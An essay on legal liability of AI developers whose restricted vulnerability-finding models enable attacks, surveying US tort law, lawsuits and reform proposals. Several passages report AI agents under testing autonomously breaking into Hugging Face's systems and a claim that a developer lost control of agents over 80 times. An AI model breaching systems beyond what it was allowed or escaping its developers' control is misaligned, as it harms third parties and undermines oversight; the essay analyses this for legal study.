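The US government decides whether to reveal a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. A board drawn from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian agencies weighs the flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public, including how likely others are to find it. The board starts from a preference for telling the vendor, and each year it reviews its decisions to keep flaws secret. The government says it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier decision. It does not publish how many it kept secret, and the process gives victims no right to sue.

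Government agencies now use restricted models. The Pentagon confirmed in May 2026 that it was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across government systems. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems and found weaknesses within hours (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Government teams can also apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier if they confirm that someone with authority over each system has approved the test in advance. That condition would exclude spying on foreign networks.

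These are all defensive uses, and no evidence has emerged that a government has kept a flaw found with a restricted model for use in an attack. But a flaw found in a ministry's copy of Windows is also a flaw in everyone else's. The Equities Process should send it to the board, which may struggle if a model finds hundreds at a time. The 2017 charter also allows for agreements with private companies that restrict what the government can disclose. Glasswing's original confidentiality terms could have imposed such a restriction, which is another reason it mattered that Anthropic changed them.

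## Can the model's developer be held liable under existing law?

No court has decided whether the developer of a restricted AI model is liable when a criminal exploits a flaw that a customer found with the model. A victim in the United States could sue for negligence, negligent entrustment or product liability, or under the computer-crime statutes. All four claims would usually fail, most often because too many events separate the developer's decision to admit the customer from the crime.

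Suppose a bank uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw in a software library and keeps the details on a badly protected server. Thieves take them and attack a hospital that runs the same library. They copy patients' records and shut down a ward, and one patient suffers lasting injury because her treatment comes too late. The bank is the obvious party to sue, but the patient would also like the developer to pay. (In the EU she would have to sue the developer under national fault rules.)

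### Negligence

The patient must show that the developer owed her a duty. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes sued over sexual abuse by their coach when they were teenagers. The California courts let the athletes sue the sport's governing body, which registered coaches and could ban them. The athletes could not sue the US Olympic Committee, which could discipline the governing body but had no direct control over the coach.

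The developer resembles the governing body in its relationship with the bank, because it can grant or cut off the bank's access. It has no such power over thieves who rob the bank, so in relation to them it is more like the Olympic Committee. New York's highest court similarly held in 2001 that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. But unlike a gun maker, which can't monitor a pistol once a dealer has it, a developer that stores prompts and answers can keep checking how customers use its model.

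Causation is harder to prove. The flaw was in the library before the model existed, the bank left the details unprotected, and the thieves committed the crime. The thieves might also have found the flaw with another model. If the evidence suggests a 60 per cent chance that they would have found it in time for the same attack, the patient loses, because she has to show that the attack probably would not have happened without the theft of the details.

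Her claim is much stronger if the thieves took the details from the developer's own stored copies. The bank's carelessness then no longer matters, and she can argue that theft was exactly the danger the developer should have guarded against. A judge accepted a similar argument at an early stage of the Capital One case. Patients who lost only money or privacy would still have to overcome the economic loss rule.

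A developer might also be negligent if it noticed a planned attack and did nothing. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province argues that the company could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A win for the province could strengthen a similar claim against a developer whose stored prompts show a customer preparing to attack a hospital. It would matter less in the bank's case, because the bank's prompts show only that it found a flaw.

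### Giving the model to the wrong customer

Negligent entrustment means giving a dangerous thing to someone who is likely to misuse it. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court held that a woman could sue K-Mart for selling a rifle to her drunk ex-boyfriend, who shot her and left her paralysed. Although selling rifles was legal, the shop was wrong to sell one to a man in his condition.

Negligent entrustment claims rarely succeed when the supplier did not deal directly with the dangerous person. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school, victims' families sued the maker of the rifle, which had reached the killer through a distributor, a shop and his mother. Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected their negligent entrustment claim in 2019 because they could not show that the maker had reason to expect its direct buyer to misuse the rifle. The court let a separate claim about the rifle's marketing continue,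 and the families settled for $73 million in 2022.

The patient has the same difficulty. A bank with a security team is about as safe a customer as a developer could choose, and the bank did not attack anyone. Poor security at the bank might count as a kind of misuse, but the patient would have to prove that the developer had reason to expect it.

Since October individuals can also apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. Checking an applicant's photo ID does not establish that he is trustworthy. If a developer admitted a bug hunter whose hacking conviction would have come up in a simple web search, and he then attacked the hospital himself, the case would be much more like K-Mart's.

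Courts would still have to extend the theory a little, since it traditionally covers physical objects and physical injuries. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and can end access at any moment. That could help the patient, because K-Mart could not take the rifle back once the customer had left.

### Suing over the model as a product

Under product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to persuade a court that the model is a product. Some judges have begun to accept this for chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.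 California courts have grouped similar claims about ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding, according to Tech Observer.

The distinction between design and ideas weakens the patient's claim, because the thieves used information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an inaccurate mushroom guide, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A description of a software flaw is much like the guide, except that the description in this case was accurate.

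She could argue instead that the model's design was unsafe because it gave the bank too much freedom. But a safer design, such as the findings-only Claude Security, would not have helped her, because the thieves stole a finding, and a Claude Security customer could have stored it just as badly.

### Computer-crime laws and the NSO Group case

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue a hacker if, for example, the attack cost at least $5,000, injured somebody or interfered with medical treatment. The patient would have a good claim against the thieves if she could find them. The developer, however, did not break into the hospital, and Congress ruled out suits under the Act for "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

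California's computer-crime statute also covers anyone who knowingly helps provide a means of illegal access. But the developer did not know about the thieves, and knowing in a general way that some customers will let criminals in is probably not enough. In 2025, in a case under a different statute, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's similar argument that American gun makers were responsible for aiding traffickers. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under the California law, so the patient would have to argue that she owns her hospital records.

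A court has held a toolmaker liable under these laws, however. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells its Pegasus spyware to governments. In 2019 the messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO for using a flaw in its calling feature to infect about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that its government customers ran the spyware, but in December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under both the federal Act and the California statute.

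In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attack and about $167 million in punitive damages, roughly 376 times the actual loss. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to nine times the loss, or just over $4 million, and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO appealed.

The case shows that a company cannot always avoid liability by blaming its customers, but it would not help the patient much. NSO wrote the exploits itself and designed them to go through WhatsApp's servers, and a customer had to supply little more than a phone number. In the patient's case, the bank chose what to scan, and the developer did not build anything for attacking the hospital. A developer that wrote and ran exploits for a government customer would be much closer to NSO's position.

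WhatsApp was also suing over its own computers and its own costs. The people whose phones NSO infected were not claimants and received nothing.

### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which was testing the agents' hacking skills, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI, unlike the developer in the bank's case, cannot blame a human criminal.

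Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued first. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, CNBC reported that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in November. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five AI companies over a wider set of dangers, citing the Hugging Face attack. All three cases are in San Francisco Superior Court.

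| | LASST | State of California | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business |
| Main claims | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer-crime law | Public nuisance; unfair competition, including misleading the public about safety | Unfair competition, with nuisance as a supporting argument |
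| Remedies sought | Orders against unauthorised access and unfair practices; legal fees | Orders to change its practices; surrender of profits; fines of $2,500 per violation | An order freezing development of the most advanced models |
| Defence so far | "Completely without merit" | Every major lab faces the problem, and the suit singles out OpenAI | None filed by 13 November |
| Status | No reported ruling | No reported ruling; no reported court response by 17 November | No reported ruling |

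None of the claimants in the three suits asks for compensation for the people whose data the agents reached, so nobody in the patient's position will be paid even if all three suits succeed. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private claimants obtain court orders but not damages, and any fines go to the government.

LASST has to show that it suffered a loss of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Hugging Face would not need that argument, because it could sue for its own costs, as WhatsApp did. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting.

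Knowledge is probably the hardest thing for LASST to prove, because the computer-crime statute covers only people who act knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI's staff either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI can answer that it did not know what they were doing until Hugging Face told it.

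California need not prove that OpenAI knew about this particular attack to establish a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the right to clean air. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says that most of the cases it has found were of low severity and had little or no impact.

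The state's best precedent is a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes even though they knew it was dangerous. The state did not have to trace the paint in any particular house to a particular company. The companies later settled for $305 million, which paid for removing the hazard but not for compensating poisoned children. A nuisance claim thus avoids some of the difficulty of proving causation but leaves out individual victims.

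The size of any fine depends on how the court counts violations. If each loss of control is one violation, the maximum for 80 of them would be $200,000. If each Californian whom OpenAI misled about its safety is one violation, the maximum for a million people would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 another California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, with each misleading communication about pelvic mesh counted as a violation.

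The four nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing artificial general intelligence and AI that improves itself, among other things, which is a very large request to make of one trial judge. The complaint also calls it unlawful to release systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in this case.

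Other suits are closer to the bank's case because a person commits the final harmful act. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts in October, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT helps users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. The Florida Attorney General sued the company in June and wants Altman held personally liable. Florida has since asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

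Regulators are looking at some of the same incidents. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers' digital security, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). In mid-October the commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's AI Office has also asked both companies for information, though lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies. Like the Wyndham case, the commission's inquiry is not a claim for damages on behalf of the people harmed.

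### When the AI acted on its own

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI it developed, modified or used cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section removes one defense, but it does not make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, and the company may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame others. LASST would therefore need to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, even though OpenAI cannot argue that the agents broke in rather than the company.

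| What happened | What the developer would like to argue | Does section 1714.46 prevent the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's agents enter a hospital's systems during a test | The agents did it on their own | Yes |
| A bank's scan strays into a hospital's systems | The model strayed on its own | Yes |
| The same stray scan | The bank set up the scan carelessly | No |
| Thieves steal a finding from the bank and attack a hospital | The thieves did it | No |
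| A criminal tells an agent to make money, and the agent chooses to attack a hospital | The agent chose the hospital | Yes |
| The same agent attack | The criminal gave the order | No |

The section barely helps the patient in the bank's case. The model did what the bank asked, and the developer can blame the thieves and the bank without blaming the model. The section matters more as criminals leave more decisions to AI agents, because an attack may then involve a human who gave a vague order and an agent that chose the victim. A court would have to decide how much of the harm each caused.

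### Does restricting a model count against its developer?

Plaintiffs suing AI developers are already citing the developers' own warnings. California points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, brought for the four nonprofits, quotes Amodei's estimate that there is roughly a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly". A decision to restrict a model could help a claimant even more, because a developer that turns away paying customers must take the danger seriously.

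The argument for a duty is that Anthropic is in much the same position as the landlord in *Kline*. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, so it could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen misuse. It also knows who its customers are, monitors most of them and can cut them off.

This reasoning penalizes caution. A developer that released the same model to everyone would create more danger but might owe less to its customers' victims, because it would have no customer list and less control over its customers. A developer's lawyers might conclude that the legally safest policy is to test little, warn nobody and sell to anyone who pays. Caution also has other legal risks. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development.

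In American courts, a claimant generally cannot prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed the danger after an accident, partly because people might otherwise leave it unfixed. If a developer tightened its vetting after an attack, this rule would probably keep the change from being used as proof that it had been careless before. The rule would not apply to a restriction that was in place before the harm.

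A court could answer the objection by deciding whether the developer owed a duty separately from whether it took enough care. The duty would come from giving other people a model that can find and exploit serious flaws, so it would apply whether or not the developer restricted access. The restriction would then count as evidence of care. A developer that vetted the bank sensibly, watched for misuse and secured its own copies of the findings would normally win. One that gave access to a convicted hacker without looking him up would normally lose, and one that knowingly released the same model to everybody, with no safeguards, would have the weakest defence.

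This seems fairer than treating the restriction as an admission, but no American court has yet imposed such a duty on an AI developer. A trial judge might well prefer to leave the question to legislators, some of whom have proposals before them. The duty also wouldn't change the result for the patient in the bank's case unless she could show that the developer's carelessness had let the thieves in.

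Anthropic warned investors ahead of its share sale that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. The nonprofits' complaint also cites a revised prospectus of 10 November, in which Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so neither warning is an admission of fault. But if Anthropic is right about the insurers, victims of such an incident could win in court and still collect only what the developer had left.

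## What duty of care do reformers want to place on AI developers?

In the bank's case, thieves steal the details of a flaw from the developer's customer and use them to attack a hospital. Under existing American law, the injured patient can rarely make the developer pay. Reformers have proposed four ways to change that, none of which is law, and the table gives a leading example of each.

| Proposal | Who may sue | Standard | Harms | Status |
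|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The state's Attorney General | Reasonable care | Mainly disasters, such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Individuals, groups of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defects | Harm from the use of an AI system | In committee in June 2026 |
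| Gabriel Weil's proposal | Injured people | Strict liability, with wider punitive damages | Harm from advanced AI | Academic proposal |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Anyone with a fault-based claim under national law | Fault, with easier proof | Whatever national law compensates | Withdrawn in 2025 |

### What negligence law already requires

In a 2024 primer for the research institute RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude that American law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, even if legislators never act. This duty covers how developers store, test and release their models. *AI Liability* (barnoldlaw, 2024) reproduces the primer's key findings.

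It is much less certain that the duty extends to crimes by others. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling a reasonably foreseeable crime. Some require the crime to have been especially foreseeable, and some reject such claims for policy reasons even then. The primer predicts that states will disagree about AI as they have about guns. It says the precautions that leading developers take against misuse would help to show that misuse was foreseeable, while the novelty of the risk would be evidence against this.

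A new law could settle that question and address two problems that lawsuits handle badly. A developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and one that sincerely believes a risk is tiny will not spend much to prevent it.

### A statutory duty of reasonable care

The best-known attempt to write the duty into a statute is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The duty included harm that a model "materially enabled", so it could have applied even when a human criminal carried out the attack.

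The Attorney General could have sued for damages and court orders. If a breach injured someone, damaged property or led to a theft, he could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later breaches. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million. Patients could not have sued under the bill, but it preserved their ordinary negligence claims.

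An attack on one hospital would rarely cause $500 million of damage, but the same carelessness can lead to small or large harms. If the developer had admitted customers without checking them, the Attorney General could have argued that it had created a risk of disaster and that one injured patient was enough for a penalty. A developer that had vetted the bank properly would have had a good defence.

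The bill also voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to a customer in return for access. Anthropic's current terms require customers to cover some third-party claims against the company, but they could not have passed on a penalty under the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

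### Product liability for AI systems

A year after the veto, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), treats AI systems as products. American courts are still divided over whether software is a product, and the bill would settle that question for AI. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

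The patient could sue in federal court within four years of discovering the harm and its cause, and no contract term could waive her rights. The hospital apparently could not sue, because the bill's list of those who may sue includes no companies, even though its headings mention harm to businesses.

She would still have to prove a defect. For a defective design, the bill normally requires proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. She might propose letting customers read the model's findings only on the developer's servers, so that the bank would have had no copy to lose. The developer would answer that engineers need the details to repair their software, and that thieves could have broken into the bank's account on those servers instead.

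Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that product liability directs a jury's attention to the finished product, while a developer's mistake may lie in how its staff tested the model, watched its users or chose its customers. He imagines a developer that lends a dangerous model to a trusted tester without properly vetting the tester, and a criminal on the tester's staff steals the model. Product liability would not apply because the developer sold nothing, but negligence would. Paid access to a restricted model probably counts as commercial distribution, but a developer's own scanning of open-source code does not.

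The bill is more lenient toward a business that uses an AI system, which would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Carelessly storing a finding would not count as either. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the business could have to pay in the developer's place. The bank could still face an ordinary negligence claim, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

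PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* listed the bill as still before the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) proposes much the same rules for Illinois.

### Strict liability for the most dangerous models

An essay in Noema argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, as American law already treats blasting rock with dynamite. Developers would then have to pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were.

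Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has developed the idea in most detail. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current law falls short because victims must prove negligence and can seldom win punitive damages, which exceed compensation for their losses. He would apply strict liability and make punitive damages easier to get. A developer whose small accident could easily have been a catastrophe would pay something for the risk it had taken as well as for the accident.

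A narrower Rhode Island bill from 2025 would have made developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would be a civil wrong or a crime for a human. The bill did not pass that year. It would not have helped the patient, because the bank's model did what the bank asked.

Weil argues for strict liability partly because negligence can be hard to prove. If the developer carelessly failed to check the bank's security, a negligence claim would require the patient to show that a check would have uncovered the unprotected server and led the developer to refuse access. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to show this. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if careless conduct raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that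 accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

Weil accepts that his method deters only disasters related to smaller, more likely accidents. This limitation matters less for software flaws than for other AI dangers, because small break-ins are common and large ones often use the same methods.

Deciding which models are dangerous enough is harder. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. A legislature would have to decide whether both models were abnormally dangerous or only Mythos Preview. Ramakrishnan thinks such a line could only rest on how much risk a model poses and what justifies releasing it, which courts already consider under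 negligence law. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to sellers of dangerous things or to activities in common use.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, though the developer receives little of the benefit. Suppose a programme for defenders earns a developer $2 million a year, prevents $50 million of losses to strangers, and causes an average of $5 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the developer loses $3 million a year and closes the programme, leaving the public $45 million worse off. Under negligence, the developer isn't liable for that harm and can keep the programme open.

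Weil answers that governments should pay for such benefits with grants or tax credits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not change how the developer responds to each request. The developer would receive the money either way, so it would still gain by refusing any search that might end in a lawsuit. An English judge gave an older reply in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a steam engine on a public road. He held that if a dangerous machine cannot earn enough to pay for its damage, its owner should stop using it.

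### Fault with easier proof

The European Commission proposed a milder approach, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. The directive would have kept national rules on fault but made fault easier for claimants to prove where AI was involved. Companies as well as individuals could have claimed under it, so the hospital could have claimed alongside its patients.

Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, a category built around uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, a court could often have presumed that the fault led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss.

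That presumption would hardly have helped the patient. The model undisputedly produced the bank's finding, but the directive still left her to prove that the thieves used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's lawmakers.

### The laws that passed

American states have had more success with disclosure rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three follow the same template. Large developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

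Illinois goes further by requiring annual outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a first for any state, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 1 January 2028 as the starting date.

These laws do not give victims a claim. In Illinois, for example, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which CMS considers "hardly a major disincentive", and the fines do not go to victims.

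The laws also concern disasters much larger than an attack on one hospital. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires the potential for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A developer can comply fully while its model contributes to any number of smaller losses.

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025. The experts rated mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 kinds of measure, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. The panel was small, and it gave its views more than a year before Mythos Preview and the Illinois law.

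### Could a published framework become the standard of care?

A patient's lawyer can still use what developers have to publish. The RAND primer explains that if most of an industry takes a precaution, courts treat failing to take it as strong evidence of negligence. If most large developers publish rules for vetting security customers, a developer that accepts anyone will have trouble defending itself.

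A developer that broke its own published rules would be in a worse position. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for not following its framework. In many states, breaking a safety statute also counts as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The developer would reply that SB 53 was meant to prevent billion-dollar disasters, and it might well win that point, but its failure to follow its own rules would still be useful evidence.

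A developer's compliance with its own safety framework should count for less, because developers write these frameworks themselves and a vague one is easy to follow. SB 1047 sensibly made the quality of a developer's safety protocol, and the developer's record of following it, "relevant but not conclusive", and directed courts to compare the protocol with those for similarly powerful models. Judge Hand treated industry custom in much the same way in the tugboat case.

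Courts would also need better records than a short public document. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes fuller safety documentation, modelled on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, so that outsiders can check a developer's claims and assign liability after an accident. The Illinois audits could supply some of this documentation from 2028, if courts let claimants see them.

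### Bills that would protect developers

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill has stalled, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

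This bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Oddly, a careless developer would be liable if its model seriously injured 99 people but could be protected if it injured 100. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by the model "with no meaningful human intervention". The shield would therefore not cover the bank's case, in which human thieves attacked one hospital.

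The bill's protection could cover cases where AI agents shut down hundreds of hospitals on their own. To qualify, the developer would have to show that it followed its protocol before releasing the model, but not that it kept following it afterwards. This is a serious gap for a restricted model, because the developer exercises much of its control by monitoring customers after they get access.

A law that shields developers from liability can require more of them in return. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure a "carrot" and ordinary lawsuits a "stick". It also considers a "net", a compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. Of the three, only the net would pay the patient whether or not the bank and the developer had been careful.

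Congress could also override state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long-term freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but President Trump has continued to press for a single national standard. Such a standard could end the publication duties in California, New York and Illinois. Its effect on negligence claims would depend on its wording, because negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers. The AI LEAD Act would instead let states adopt stronger protections. Most of the experts Romanosky and colleagues consulted thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

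### Would developers stop helping defenders?

A developer that fears lawsuits over restricted models could easily protect itself by turning away independent bug hunters, who can't pay damages for a mistake. It could also give customers a list of findings instead of the model itself, or close the programme. Each step would leave some flaws unfound, and the maintainers with the least money would probably lose help first.

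Attackers would still have other tools. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates the gap between models that anyone can download and the best closed ones. On that estimate, downloadable models should by now be about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April. Their developers cannot withdraw access and have no record of what users ask.

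If criminals use a downloaded model, victims will struggle to prove which one it was, because the developer has no logs of its use. A developer that sells access through its own servers keeps logs that could prove the case against it. Ramakrishnan points out that this difference rewards riskier releases under any liability rule. Under negligence, releasing a dangerous model openly without good reason at least increases a developer's chance of losing in court. Strict liability lacks this deterrent because the developer's reasons do not matter.

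Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers or writing them down. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough and government bodies or independent experts should check whether developers are investigating risks properly. Compulsory audits would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer could no longer choose what to examine.

Supporters of liability can answer that the same duty should apply to open releases. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and would bar those that refused from supplying their systems there. This might work against a company with American customers, but it would do little about a model that people have already copied to their own computers.

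A duty to take reasonable care in vetting users, monitoring their use and securing stored findings would discourage developers from working with defenders less than strict liability would. Anthropic already does all three to some extent, so a careful developer would have little new to pay for. But if only the bank had been careless, the patient would have no claim against the developer, whereas strict liability would give her one.

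Ramakrishnan thinks that as capable models spread, openly releasing a powerful hacking model might eventually do more good than harm, because defenders would gain more from it than attackers who already had similar tools. He treats this as an open empirical question. A court applying reasonable care could consider the answer case by case, while a legislature that had listed certain capabilities as abnormally dangerous would have to amend the list.

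## How would different rules divide the loss?

Even if lawmakers gave every party a duty of care, a court would still have to divide each loss among the parties that breached that duty. American states divide losses differently, and the differences matter most when one of the parties has no money. In the hypothetical case below, the victims of a single attack recover between nothing and $10 million, depending on the rule.

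### Who ought to pay?

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider. If a $10 guard would stop a mower from cutting users' fingers, the maker can prevent the injuries more cheaply by fitting one than thousands of users can by staying constantly alert. Holding the maker liable gives it a reason to fit the guard.

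With software, the least-cost avoider changes over the life of a flaw. Finding a flaw has become cheap for almost anyone with the right model. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cites Anthropic's figures for OpenBSD: a scan of the whole system cost under $20,000, and the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Checking a fix is harder. In a test on 63 real crashes, the best AI systems repaired about 71 per cent correctly, but around a fifth of their patches passed every automatic check and were still wrong. Catching those errors takes someone who knows what the code is supposed to do, usually the vendor.

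Until a patch exists, the vendor is normally the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that could prevent the loss most cheaply. After that it is normally the operator, who only has to install the patch. If details of the vulnerability leak, it is whoever stored them badly. Where nobody can tell who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi favoured placing the loss on the party best able to make deals with the others. That also tends to be the vendor, which has contracts with its customers and can pay outsiders to report flaws. A model developer has contracts with its access holders but often none with the vendor whose code they scan.

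A second principle is that the party at fault should pay. It has the strongest moral appeal, and it could make any of the four parties liable, or several at once. If everyone took reasonable care and thieves still got in, nobody is at fault and the victims bear the loss.

Some writers would put the loss on whoever profits from the activity. That would mainly be the vendor, which sold the software, and the operator, which uses it to earn money. The case against the AI developer is weaker. Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's partners free usage, so it may well have lost money on the first searches for vulnerabilities, though it gained publicity and a stronger position with large customers.

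Lastly, a court or legislature could place the loss on whoever can pay it or buy insurance against it. A loss of $500 may be a month's rent to a patient, but a vendor with a million customers could recover $10 million by adding $10 to each bill. This rule favours suing the largest vendors and AI developers, and it excuses volunteers and most lone researchers. It also risks making rich companies pay for harm caused by other people's carelessness.

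### One attack with four parties at fault

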